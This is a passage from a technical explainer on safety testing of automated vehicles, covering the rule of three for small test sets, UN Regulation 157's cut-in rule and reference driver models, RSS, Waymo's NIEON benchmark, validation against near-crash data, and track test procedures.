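A set built around one system can also miss the weak points of another. The few-shot method places its cases where the surrogates disagree, so it may barely test a region where they all drive safely but the real vehicle does not. The Michigan set omits trivial cut-ins because they need almost no braking. This is reasonable for a system that mainly fails by braking too late, but not for one that sometimes loses track of a car travelling alongside it at the same speed.

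Finally, a few passes say little about rare failures. If a vehicle fails a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* randomly drawn cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

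This is the rule of three. After 30 passes without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 10% is still possible.

| Passes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row uses the exact formula, since the approximation is too rough for so few tests. Running the same case three times does not triple *n*, because the repeats don't test other gaps and speeds. The 36 Michigan cut-ins would therefore leave a failure rate of about 8% possible, even if the team had drawn them at random.

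In 2025, Autoware passed all 53 left-turn cases and all 40 roundabout cases. By the same rule, its failure rates could still have been as high as about 6% and 8%. In 2026 it crashed in 2.6% of the left-turn runs and 6.7% of the roundabout runs. The system may have become worse, but the 2025 results did not rule out failure rates this high.

Passing a hard case is stronger evidence of safety than passing an easy one, but a small set of hard cases can still miss a high crash rate. Suppose a vehicle passes 30 cases drawn at random from the hardest 1% of cut-ins and never fails an easier one. It could still fail 10% of that hardest 1%, or one cut-in in 1,000. At one cut-in every 8 km, as in the Safety Pilot recordings, it would crash every 8,000 km. US drivers have about one police-reported lane-change or merge crash every 9.5 million km, based on Wang's figures.

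## Deciding which collisions a vehicle must avoid

Some cut-ins leave no driver enough room to stop. In the 10 m cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle would have had to brake at 9.3 m/s² after a normal delay, which is close to the maximum braking possible on a dry road. Testers can't fail a vehicle for every such collision, because no vehicle would pass, but excusing every difficult case would let almost any vehicle pass. They therefore need a reference that separates the collisions a vehicle must avoid from those it may not be able to avoid.

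*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of pass mark that ISO 34502 allows. One is a limit on how often hazardous behaviour may occur, for example per hour of driving. The other is a reference driver model, a mathematical description of a competent and careful driver. With this second option, the vehicle must avoid any collision that the model would avoid.

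UN Regulation No. 157 takes the second approach. It forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", sets a fixed rule for ordinary cut-ins, and offers two driver models as guidance on what counts as preventable.

### The fixed rule for cut-ins

The United Nations regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in if three conditions hold:

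- The other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its forward speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before its front tyre reaches a line 0.3 m past the lane marking.
- When the tyre reaches that line, the time to collision is more than (*v* − *u*)/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the speed of the ego vehicle and *u* that of the other vehicle, both in m/s.

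The first term of the formula is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact. The extra 0.35 s leaves some time for the braking to take effect. The table shows the limits for several closing speeds.

| Closing speed | Time to collision at the line | Gap at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
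| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

Under the visibility condition, the system does not have to avoid a collision when the other car swerves in very quickly or comes out from behind a truck at the last moment. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 1.15 m sideways to reach the reference point, 0.3 m past the lane marking. At a steady lateral speed above 1.6 m/s, it gets there in less than the 0.72 s of visibility the rule requires, so the rule no longer applies.

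The rule also excludes cars that brake while cutting in, although a little braking can turn an easy cut-in into a collision. Outside the three conditions, the regulation still forbids the system to deactivate or change its control strategy unreasonably, and the general duty to avoid preventable collisions still applies. The two driver models help to determine which collisions that duty covers.

### Model 1: fixed delays

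The first model, which de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations included as the "careful and competent driver", can only brake. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The driver begins to perceive the cut-in when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s passes before the vehicle starts to slow down.
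4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s. Otherwise, the driver waits until it is.
5. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Once the other vehicle is fully in front, the limit rises to 0.85 g.

In the cut-in from the first section, the ego vehicle travels at 110 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, so the closing speed is 8.33 m/s. The table shows how much of the gap each stage uses up, with the 0.774 g limit throughout.

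| Stage | Duration | Closing speed at the end | Gap used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the risk | 0.40 s | 8.33 m/s | 3.3 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 8.33 m/s | 6.3 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 6.06 m/s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking | 0.80 s | 0 | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | | 16.5 m |

During the build-up, the deceleration averages half its final value, so the closing speed falls by 0.5 × 7.59 × 0.6 = 2.28 m/s. Full braking then removes the remaining 6.06 m/s in 6.06²/(2 × 7.59) = 2.4 m. Model 1 therefore avoids the collision if the gap is at least 16.5 m when perception starts. The minimum gap in the earlier example was only 13.2 m because it was measured 0.4 s later, once the driver had recognised the cut-in.

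The main weakness of Model 1 is its fixed delays, which mean that it always begins to brake 1.15 s after perception starts. At a lateral speed of 1 m/s, the other car starts to overlap the ego vehicle's path after 1.3 s, just after the braking begins. At 2 m/s, the overlap starts after 0.66 s, about half a second before the braking begins. A person who saw a car swerve that sharply would probably react faster than the model does.

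The 2 s threshold causes a different problem at high speed. Above a closing speed of about 93 km/h, or 102 km/h with the 0.85 g limit, the model starts braking too late to avoid a collision. Suppose a car pulls out of the hard shoulder at 20 km/h, 200 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h, and holds its speed. Model 1 does not brake until the gap is 61 m, and it crashes. Applied literally, the model would class this collision as unpreventable, although an attentive driver would have more than six seconds to react. The fixed rule still requires the system to avoid the car.

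### Model 2: the Fuzzy Safety Model

The second model brakes earlier and more gently. It first checks whether the two vehicles are on course to meet, then calculates how dangerous the gap is, and brakes in proportion. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, which grades a danger between 0 and 1 instead of treating it as present or absent.

The lateral check finds a risk if all of these are true:

- The rear of the other vehicle is ahead of the front of the ego vehicle.
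- The other vehicle is moving sideways towards the ego vehicle.
- The ego vehicle is faster.
- lateral gap / lateral speed < (*g* + both vehicle lengths) / (*v* − *u*) + 0.1 s, where *g* is the gap along the road.

The left side of the last condition is the time until the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path. The right side is the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past the other car, plus a small margin. If the ego vehicle will get past in time, the model does not brake.

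If the lateral check finds a risk, the model calculates two metrics. The proactive metric (PFS) indicates whether the gap would be enough if the other vehicle suddenly braked hard. It compares the gap with a safe distance *S* and an unsafe distance *U*:

*S* = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2

*U* = 0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

The formulas assume that the other vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² and that the ego vehicle reacts after 0.75 s. The ego vehicle then brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² in the formula for *S* and at its maximum of 6 m/s² in the formula for *U*. The metric is 0 if *g* − 2 is above *S* and 1 if it is below *U*. In between, it is (*S* − (*g* − 2))/(*S* − *U*). *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this calculation counts the 2 m standstill distance twice, once in *S* and once in the gap.

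The critical metric (CFS) indicates whether a collision is likely even if the other vehicle holds its speed. If the ego vehicle's speed is constant, the two distances are

*S*<sub>c</sub> = 0.75(*v* − *u*) + (*v* − *u*)²/(2 × 4)

*U*<sub>c</sub> = 0.75(*v* − *u*) + (*v* − *u*)²/(2 × 6)

This metric is 0 if *g* is at least *S*<sub>c</sub>, 1 if *g* is below *U*<sub>c</sub>, and (*S*<sub>c</sub> − *g*)/(*S*<sub>c</sub> − *U*<sub>c</sub>) in between. If the ego vehicle is already slowing down, the model calculates the speed the vehicle will have after 0.75 s and uses that in the second term.

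The braking rule combines the metrics:

- If CFS is above 0, the deceleration is 4 + 2 × CFS, in m/s².
- If CFS is 0, it is 4 × PFS.

The braking starts 0.75 s later and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in Model 1.

For the cut-in at 110 and 80 km/h, *S* is 106.3 m, *U* is 65.4 m, *S*<sub>c</sub> is 14.9 m, and *U*<sub>c</sub> is 12.0 m. The table shows the model's deceleration at several gaps when the lateral check has found a risk.

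| Gap | PFS | CFS | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 m/s² |
| 80 m | 0.69 | 0 | 2.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 14 m | 1 | 0.32 | 4.6 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² |

The lateral check has no minimum lateral speed, so Model 2 can respond to ordinary drift within a lane. Vehicles that are staying in their lane often drift sideways at up to 0.17 m/s. If a car 75 m ahead in the next lane drifts at that speed, it would take 10 s to reach the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle would need slightly longer to get past. The model therefore brakes at 3.3 m/s², although the other driver is probably not changing lanes.

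### Different answers for the same cut-in

The fixed rule and the two models measure the gap at different moments, so the table converts each limit to the gap when the other car first moves sideways from the centre of its lane. The conversion assumes a closing speed of 30 km/h and cars 1.8 m wide. It also assumes that the ego vehicle holds its speed until it reacts or, for the fixed rule, until the other car reaches the line.

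| Lateral speed | Fixed rule | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 22.4 m | 21.0 m | 14 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 18.3 m | 19.7 m | 14 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 15.1 m | 18.6 m | 14 m |

Model 2 is the strictest reference here, even though it never brakes harder than 6 m/s², because it starts reacting as soon as the other car moves. Model 1 is stricter than the fixed rule for slow cut-ins but more lenient for fast ones.

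Suppose a car cuts in at 1 m/s from a gap of 19 m and the vehicle under test hits it. The vehicle should have avoided the collision under the fixed rule and Model 2, but the collision was unpreventable under Model 1. The fixed rule is binding, so it decides the outcome here. If the other car had also braked, only the models would apply, and the annex does not rank them. It states only that "guidance can be taken" from either, and that an automated system may be able to avoid some collisions that a human could not.

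Liu and colleagues do not use a reference driver in the Michigan skill tests. They treat a cut-in as feasible if the vehicle can avoid a collision by braking at no more than 7.06 m/s². This limit is simple and strict, but it allows no reaction time. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, it corresponds to a gap of only 4.9 m.

They then grade separately how cautious the vehicle was compared with human drivers. Autoware had 98 of its 108 cut-in runs in the most cautious of five categories when graded by minimum time to collision. When graded by the smallest gap it kept, only 20 runs were in that category, and 18 were in the two least cautious. A vehicle can look extremely cautious on one measure and ordinary on another, which is a reason not to use these grades to decide whether it passes.

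### When the lead vehicle brakes

For car-following, the body of Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. This strict rule is reasonable because the system chooses its own following distance. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation specifies the minimum, which for a car rises from a headway of 1.1 s at 10 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, each country's traffic rules apply.

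Model 1 starts to perceive a risk when the lead vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². The 0.4 s evaluation, the 0.75 s delay and the build-up then follow as in a cut-in. According to the annex, this driver can avoid a lead vehicle braking at up to 1 g from a headway of 2 s. The claim holds up to the system's top speed, but only just:

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 2 s headway | 33.3 m | 72.2 m |
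| Lead vehicle's stopping distance at 1 g | 14.2 m | 66.5 m |
| Room for the ego vehicle to stop | 47.5 m | 138.7 m |
| Model 1's stopping distance | 42.3 m | 138.1 m |
| Margin | 5.1 m | 0.6 m |

At 60 km/h and the minimum following distance of 26.7 m, however, the ego vehicle has only 40.8 m to stop, and Model 1 would hit the lead vehicle at about 17 km/h. The binding rule therefore requires vehicles to avoid a collision that Model 1 cannot. Taken literally, the 5 m/s² threshold also means that the model never reacts to a lead vehicle braking steadily to a stop at 4 m/s², even though an ordinary driver would handle this easily.

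Model 2 skips the lateral check, because both vehicles are already in the same lane, and applies its two metrics to the lead vehicle. It can brake before the lead vehicle does. If both vehicles are doing 110 km/h with a headway of 1.5 s, the proactive metric is 0.76 and the model brakes at 3.0 m/s² to increase the gap. It would brake at 1.4 m/s² even at the regulation's minimum distance for 60 km/h.

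In de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations of a braking lead vehicle, Model 2 collided far less often than Model 1. Some of that difference probably arises because, in simulations that begin with a short headway, Model 2 has already slowed down before the lead vehicle brakes hard.

In a cut-out, neither model can start reacting until the departing vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the lane centre. The annex states that if Model 1 was following the departing vehicle at a headway of 2 s, it can stop for a stationary vehicle that the cut-out reveals.

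### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, starts from a different idea. It defines what each road user owes the others, so a vehicle is responsible for a collision only if it broke one of the rules. The rule for following another vehicle is a minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

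If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula describes a worst case in which the lead vehicle, travelling at *u*, brakes at its maximum rate *B*. The ego vehicle, travelling at *v*, speeds up at *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at *b*, the minimum braking required of it. If the ego vehicle keeps this distance and responds as required, it cannot hit a lead vehicle that brakes at *B* or less.

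The mathematical guarantee depends on four constants that someone has to choose. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 110 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.75 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *B* = 7 m/s². If the ego vehicle is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s², it has to stay 85 m behind, a headway of 2.8 s. If it is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², it needs only 42 m, or 1.4 s. Regulators in two countries could therefore adopt the same formula, yet one could require half the distance that the other does.

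When *a* = 0, the formula gives the safe distance used in Model 2's proactive metric, apart from the 2 m standstill distance. Model 2 uses this distance to grade its response instead of treating it as a strict limit.

In a cut-in, the car changing lanes must leave the safe distance. In the example at 110 and 80 km/h, that is at least 74 m with the constants above, even assuming the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead breaks the rule and is responsible for a collision. RSS still requires the ego vehicle to avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another.

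A pass mark based on responsibility alone would be too lenient, because human drivers avoid many collisions that would have been someone else's fault. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, however, RSS used as a driver model collided in fewer cut-ins than either UN model, so it set a stricter standard.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its vehicles with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

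NIEON's response time depends on the situation. It builds on *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, in which Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that reaction times from controlled experiments do not transfer well to real traffic, where it is often unclear which event the driver is reacting to. In their approach, a driver reacts once another road user's behaviour has become surprising enough. The response time rises linearly with the "ramp-up time", the time the surprising event takes to unfold. A sudden swerve therefore produces a faster response than a slow drift, a difference that Model 1 does not capture.

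NIEON can also steer. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver must choose one maneuver without knowing how each would end, so taking the best outcome makes the benchmark harder to beat.

The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a sudden lane change. Kusano and colleagues sort them into 35 groups by the type of conflict and road user. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

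- **Collisions:** any contact, except when the Waymo vehicle is stationary or hit only from behind.
- **Serious injury events:** collisions in which the estimated chance of a serious injury to someone exceeds a limit. The limit is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The set used for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 52% of which involved other vehicles. The system met both criteria.

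Waymo compares totals within each group of scenarios, whereas under Regulation No. 157 a single preventable collision is a failure. In a group of 400 scenarios, Waymo's system may collide in ten that NIEON avoids, provided it avoids at least ten in which NIEON collides. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every variation is impractical, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three manoeuvres. Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but good results in one kind of cut-in can still hide bad results in another kind in the same group.

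A test set full of very easy or impossible scenarios would make almost any two drivers look equal. To check for this, the team varies NIEON's response time and tests whether its collision rate changes significantly in each scenario group. If it does not, they add scenarios. This check is useful because it does not depend on how the vehicle under test performs, and the UN regulation lacks it.

Coverage is harder to establish. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the system on the road. Of these, 106 (a quarter) were of kinds missing from the scenario set, including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. The team then added scenarios for the missing kinds.

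Waymo also decides how strict its own benchmark is. It uses a faster NIEON for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles and says it tightens both over time. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the result is not a crash rate. In a reconstruction of real fatal collisions, NIEON in the role of the responding driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk, which suggests it is a demanding standard. But Kusano and colleagues report only that the system met the criterion, so outsiders cannot judge how narrowly it passed.

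In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, for "reference driver". Waymo (2026) describes it as fully automated, so it can run on thousands of scenarios without people labelling each one. The company has released research code for non-commercial use. The underlying model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), predicts several possible futures for the other vehicle and chooses the actions that lead to the least surprising and most desirable outcome. It re-plans only when enough evidence has built up that its current plan no longer fits.

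The model also addresses the problem that makes Model 2 brake for a drifting car. Schumann and colleagues found that if the modeled driver predicted other cars' movements only from what is physically possible, it would expect cars in the next lane to move over at any time. They therefore made the driver assume that other cars will stay in their lane until there is evidence that they won't.

The ReD model was compared with human data in three situations: a braking lead vehicle, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane, and a vehicle failing to give way at a junction. Its parameters were set by hand to match the first two situations, then kept unchanged for a test on the third. None of the three is a cut-in from an adjacent lane in the same direction, so the evidence supports using ReD for car-following more directly than for cut-ins.

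### Comparing the UN models with real drivers

A reference driver that reacts too slowly allows collisions that people would avoid, while one that reacts too early may set a standard that no human could meet. Two studies have tested which of these problems the UN models have.

Mattas and colleagues, who developed Model 2, applied both models to highD, the German motorway recordings. In many events, Model 2 braked for vehicles in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. The recordings contain no near-crashes, so they can show when a model brakes unnecessarily but not whether it would avoid a collision that real drivers avoid.

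Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, used near-crashes instead. They took 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, the US study of volunteers' cars, and reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video. They then removed the human driver's reaction by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the moment it had begun to slow down, and replaced the driver with each model in turn.

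| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In all three of Model 1's crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, as expected from the fixed delays. Model 2 braked more than 2 s before the human driver in five events. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away.

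In 63% of the events, the human drivers started to slow down while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The figure was 71% for Model 2, but only 35% for Model 1 in the events where it braked.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 does not behave like a competent and careful driver in near-crashes and that Model 2 may be too careful. They recommend adding a measure of urgency to both, such as the time until the other car enters the lane. Model 1 could then react faster to a swerve, and Model 2 could ignore a slowly drifting car that would take many seconds to enter the lane.

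### How strong the evidence is

The sample is small, and 14 of the 38 events could not have produced a crash, because they ended without a collision even when the ego vehicle did not react. Model 1 crashed in three of the remaining 24, or 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 32%. Model 2 crashed in none of them, which is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 12%. The difference in timing is much better established, since it appears in most events for both models.

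The 38 events are also a selection from the 685 cut-ins found in a database search. An earlier project reviewed the first 209 with usable data and kept 51. It removed cut-ins that happened at very low speed or on curves, had poor video, or did not look dangerous, as well as those in which distraction contributed or the driver steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues then dropped another 13. Excluding distracted drivers is fair because the models are meant to represent attentive ones, but excluding drivers who steered could remove some of the most urgent cases, where braking alone would not have been enough.

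The human drivers avoided a collision in every near-crash by definition, so comparing crash counts favours them. This bias is probably small, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes.

It is less clear whether the drivers in the sample were better or worse than average. In an earlier preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report that 66% of them were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers. Young drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. Near-crashes were also identified mainly by harsh braking or swerving, so the sample would have left out careful drivers who slowed down early and inattentive ones who never reacted but avoided a crash by luck. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, Model 1's late braking is even harder to defend.

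The way the study times reactions may exaggerate how late Model 1 was. It counts the human reaction as starting when deceleration reaches 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce just by lifting off the accelerator, whereas the model goes straight from constant speed to braking. Some of the 0.5 s median delay may therefore be the time people take to move their foot to the brake, though that would not explain the three crashes.

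Early braking is a less serious fault in a model that sets a pass mark than it would be in a car. Model 2 is used only to classify collisions as preventable or unpreventable, and the vehicle under test does not have to brake when the model does. The regulation also calls for "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles cutting in, which favours an early reaction.

Early braking can still distort the test result, as Olleja and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the ego vehicle, stays in its lane for a second or two, and then swerves in. Model 2 brakes at the first drift and has slowed enough to avoid the collision, whereas a careful human would have ignored the drift and crashed. An automated vehicle that crashed would then fail the test, even though no reasonable driver could have foreseen the collision. A manufacturer might respond by making its system brake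 for every drift, which would annoy passengers and could endanger the traffic behind.

The 2024 preprint went further and argued that an automated vehicle should generally react at the same time as the reference driver. The published version drops this requirement, because an automated vehicle can combine braking and steering and may be safe with different timing. The published position is better, because a pass mark should limit collisions, and perhaps unnecessary hard braking, rather than require the vehicle to match human reaction times.

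On this evidence, Model 1 should not be the only reference for cut-ins, because a vehicle could match it and still hit cars that ordinary drivers avoid. Model 2 is the safer choice for a regulator, provided someone reviews the collisions it classifies as preventable only because it responds to an early drift. No near-crash study or comparable test supports either model for a braking lead vehicle, since Olleja and colleagues examined only cut-ins.

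### Later use and new rules

Researchers still use Model 2 with the regulation's original parameters, including in the 2026 paper on adversarial scenarios. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) uses it to judge whether a car with lane-change assistance leaves enough room for the vehicle behind. The paper gives another reason why real drivers may brake less than the model does: they temporarily accept shorter gaps after a lane change.

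Regulation No. 157 was among dozens of UN regulations up for amendment in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, so anyone applying the two models should check the current text. The new UN rules for automated driving systems keep the human benchmark, described in the January 2026 draft as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

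Because those rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on fixed pass/fail criteria, manufacturers will probably have to choose a reference driver and defend it. At a lateral speed of 1 m/s and a closing speed of 30 km/h, a manufacturer that chose Model 1 could excuse collisions in cut-ins that began up to 19.7 m ahead, while one that chose Model 2 would have to avoid collisions in cut-ins that began about 14 m ahead or farther. An assessor can guard against a convenient choice by asking for results under several reference drivers and for evidence that each one avoids crashing in situations where real drivers narrowly avoid it.

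## Running the tests on a track and in simulation

Testers need to know exactly what situation a vehicle faced before they can decide whether it should have avoided a collision. On a track, they have to steer a soft target car into the right place at the right moment while the ego vehicle drives itself. In simulation, they can place vehicles exactly, but the sensors, brakes and tyres are only modelled.

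### A cut-in run from start to finish

The target is a full-size soft car that the ego vehicle can hit without damage. It rides on a low, self-propelled platform. The platform and the ego vehicle both use satellite positioning, and a radio link lets the platform time its lane change based on the ego vehicle's position.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems* (2024) includes two cut-ins by a car. In the faster one, the ego vehicle travels at 120 km/h and the target at 70 km/h in the next lane:

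1. The driver sets the cruise control to 120 km/h on the car's own display, chooses the shortest following distance, and switches on steering assistance.
2. Both systems have to be active before the time to collision falls to 10 s, which is a gap of 139 m.
3. At a gap of 64 m, the target starts to change lanes. It moves 3.5 m sideways over 60 m of road, which takes 3.1 s.
4. If the ego vehicle has not slowed by the end of the lane change, the gap is 20.8 m and the time to collision is 1.5 s.
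5. The ego vehicle either slows to the target's speed or hits it.
6. The laboratory checks the recordings and scores the run.

In the slower cut-in, the time to collision reaches zero just as the target arrives in the middle of the lane. In the table, the ego vehicle is assumed to hold its speed until it brakes at 5 m/s².

| | Slower cut-in | Faster cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
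| Target's speed | 10 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Duration of the lane change | 5.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Gap at the start | 58 m | 64 m |
| Gap at the end | 0 m | 20.8 m |
| Latest moment to start braking | 1.1 s before the end | 0.1 s after the end |

The car earns a full point if its cruise control avoids the collision while braking at no more than about 5 m/s². It earns half a point if the cruise control reduces the impact speed by more than 5 km/h before emergency braking activates. A car that avoids the collision only through emergency braking can therefore score nothing, because this part of the rating measures how well the cruise control anticipates.

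### Tolerances, valid runs and repeats

For cut-ins by a motorcyclist dummy, the 2024 protocol allows the target to deviate by up to 0.15 m sideways from its path, 2° in heading and 0.5 km/h in speed. The sideways tolerance matters most. With the test vehicle at 120 km/h and the target at 70 km/h, a target that is 0.5 km/h too slow throughout the lane change shortens the final gap by 0.4 m. A target that lags 0.15 m behind its planned sideways position reaches the lane marking about 0.1 s late, during which the gap shrinks by about 1.3 m.

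The ego vehicle also has to be in the right place. For emergency braking tests, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines the error in its position as the distance between where the front of the ego vehicle should be and where it is when the target reaches a set point.

Laboratories also need a common definition of an impact, because a soft target car has no precise edge. Euro NCAP draws a virtual box around the target and a line through seven points across the front of the ego vehicle. The impact speed is the ego vehicle's speed when the line meets the box.

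A run is valid if the target stayed within its tolerances and the ego vehicle started at the right speed with the right systems active. Validity should never depend on the outcome, or testers could discard a collision as a bad run. They also need to decide in advance how to treat runs in which the safety driver takes over.

One run per case is rarely enough. A car that fails a particular cut-in 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing a single run and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. Results can also differ between tracks. Leggett and Calcroft report in *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* that the first tests in a British trial found one cut-out to be beyond the car's limit, but the same car avoided the collision at two other tracks. The lead vehicle may explain some of the difference, because the first team used a Ford Fiesta and the other two used cars with sharper steering.

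### When the vehicle slows too early

A cautious vehicle can reduce or prevent the planned conflict. If an automated vehicle in the faster cut-in brakes at just 1 m/s² as soon as the target moves sideways, the time to collision at the end of the lane change is 2.4 s instead of 1.5 s, and the required deceleration is 2.3 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s². If the vehicle slows to 70 km/h while it is still 80 m behind, the gap never shrinks to 64 m, so the target never changes lanes.

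In the Waymo trials by Schnelle and colleagues, the vehicle repeatedly detected hazards earlier than the tests intended. In the cut-out test, its sensors detected the stationary car over the top of the lead vehicle, so it slowed before the lead vehicle moved away, and the team had to use a taller lead vehicle. In a test with a child pedestrian, the vehicle detected the dummy before it went behind the parked cars. The team added two more parked vehicles and put objects under the cars to block the view beneath them.

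The vehicle also slowed for parked cars that it could not clearly classify and for a junction on the test track, both unrelated to the planned hazard. The team removed the side road and a stop sign from the vehicle's digital map and covered the real signs. Schnelle and colleagues warn that such changes could be used to manipulate results, and that even without manipulation, a vehicle using a map made for a test track may not behave as it would on real roads.

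The cut-in worked as specified, but the vehicle braked only gently and kept well clear of the target. The team then reduced the cut-in distances from the specified 10.7 and 7.5 m to 6 and 3 m. The table shows roughly how much harder this makes the test, assuming that both vehicles are travelling at 40 km/h when the target starts to brake at 0.5 g and that the ego vehicle starts braking 0.75 s later.

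| Gap when the target starts to brake | Deceleration needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|
| 10.7 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 7.5 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 6 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 3 m | 9.1 m/s² |

At 3 m, a driver with that delay would need almost all the grip of a dry road. The Waymo vehicle avoided contact in this and all the other tests, so it must have reacted sooner or widened the gap beforehand.

The target's platform has a specified braking limit of 0.8 g, but the team could not repeatably brake it harder than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels. Partly because of such limits, none of the car-to-car tests had a high potential for severe injury, even after the changes.

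### How to score a conflict that never happens

Slowing early should count in a vehicle's favour, because avoiding dangerous situations is part of driving well. But it leaves the vehicle's response to a late hazard untested, so Schnelle and colleagues caution that passing the unmodified tests may create false confidence.

Testers can solve that problem by making the test harder until the vehicle has to brake sharply, but then a cautious vehicle faces a 3 m cut-in while a less cautious one faces 7.5 m, and their passes aren't comparable. It would be fairer to run every vehicle through the same steps of difficulty and report whether the planned conflict occurred and, if it did, whether the vehicle avoided a collision. Testers should also calculate the required deceleration from the recorded run, as Liu and colleagues did in Michigan, instead of relying on the planned value.

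The other practical difficulty is timing the target's launch. Testers usually find the right moment by repeating the run, which works poorly if the ego vehicle behaves a little differently each time. Schnelle and colleagues suggest triggering the target from the automated vehicle's own planning data. That would make runs more repeatable, but an independent laboratory would then depend on the manufacturer for the trigger signal.

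### Why detection can be harder than braking

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and their colleagues ran track tests to see whether the Fuzzy Safety Model can grade cut-ins by difficulty as well as sort them into preventable and unpreventable (Vass, Mattas and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that the tests are feasible and that the model grades preventable cut-ins effectively. Such grades would help a laboratory that can run only a few tests choose cases ranging from easy to hard. Mattas helped develop the model, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing.

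The model calculates danger from positions and speeds alone. The British trial suggests that this can miss the hardest part of a cut-in. Leggett and Calcroft wanted to develop a consumer rating for automated lane keeping systems, but no car with such a system was on sale, so they used a 2021 Toyota C-HR with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. The car travelled at 60 km/h, and the target cut in at 20 to 50 km/h.

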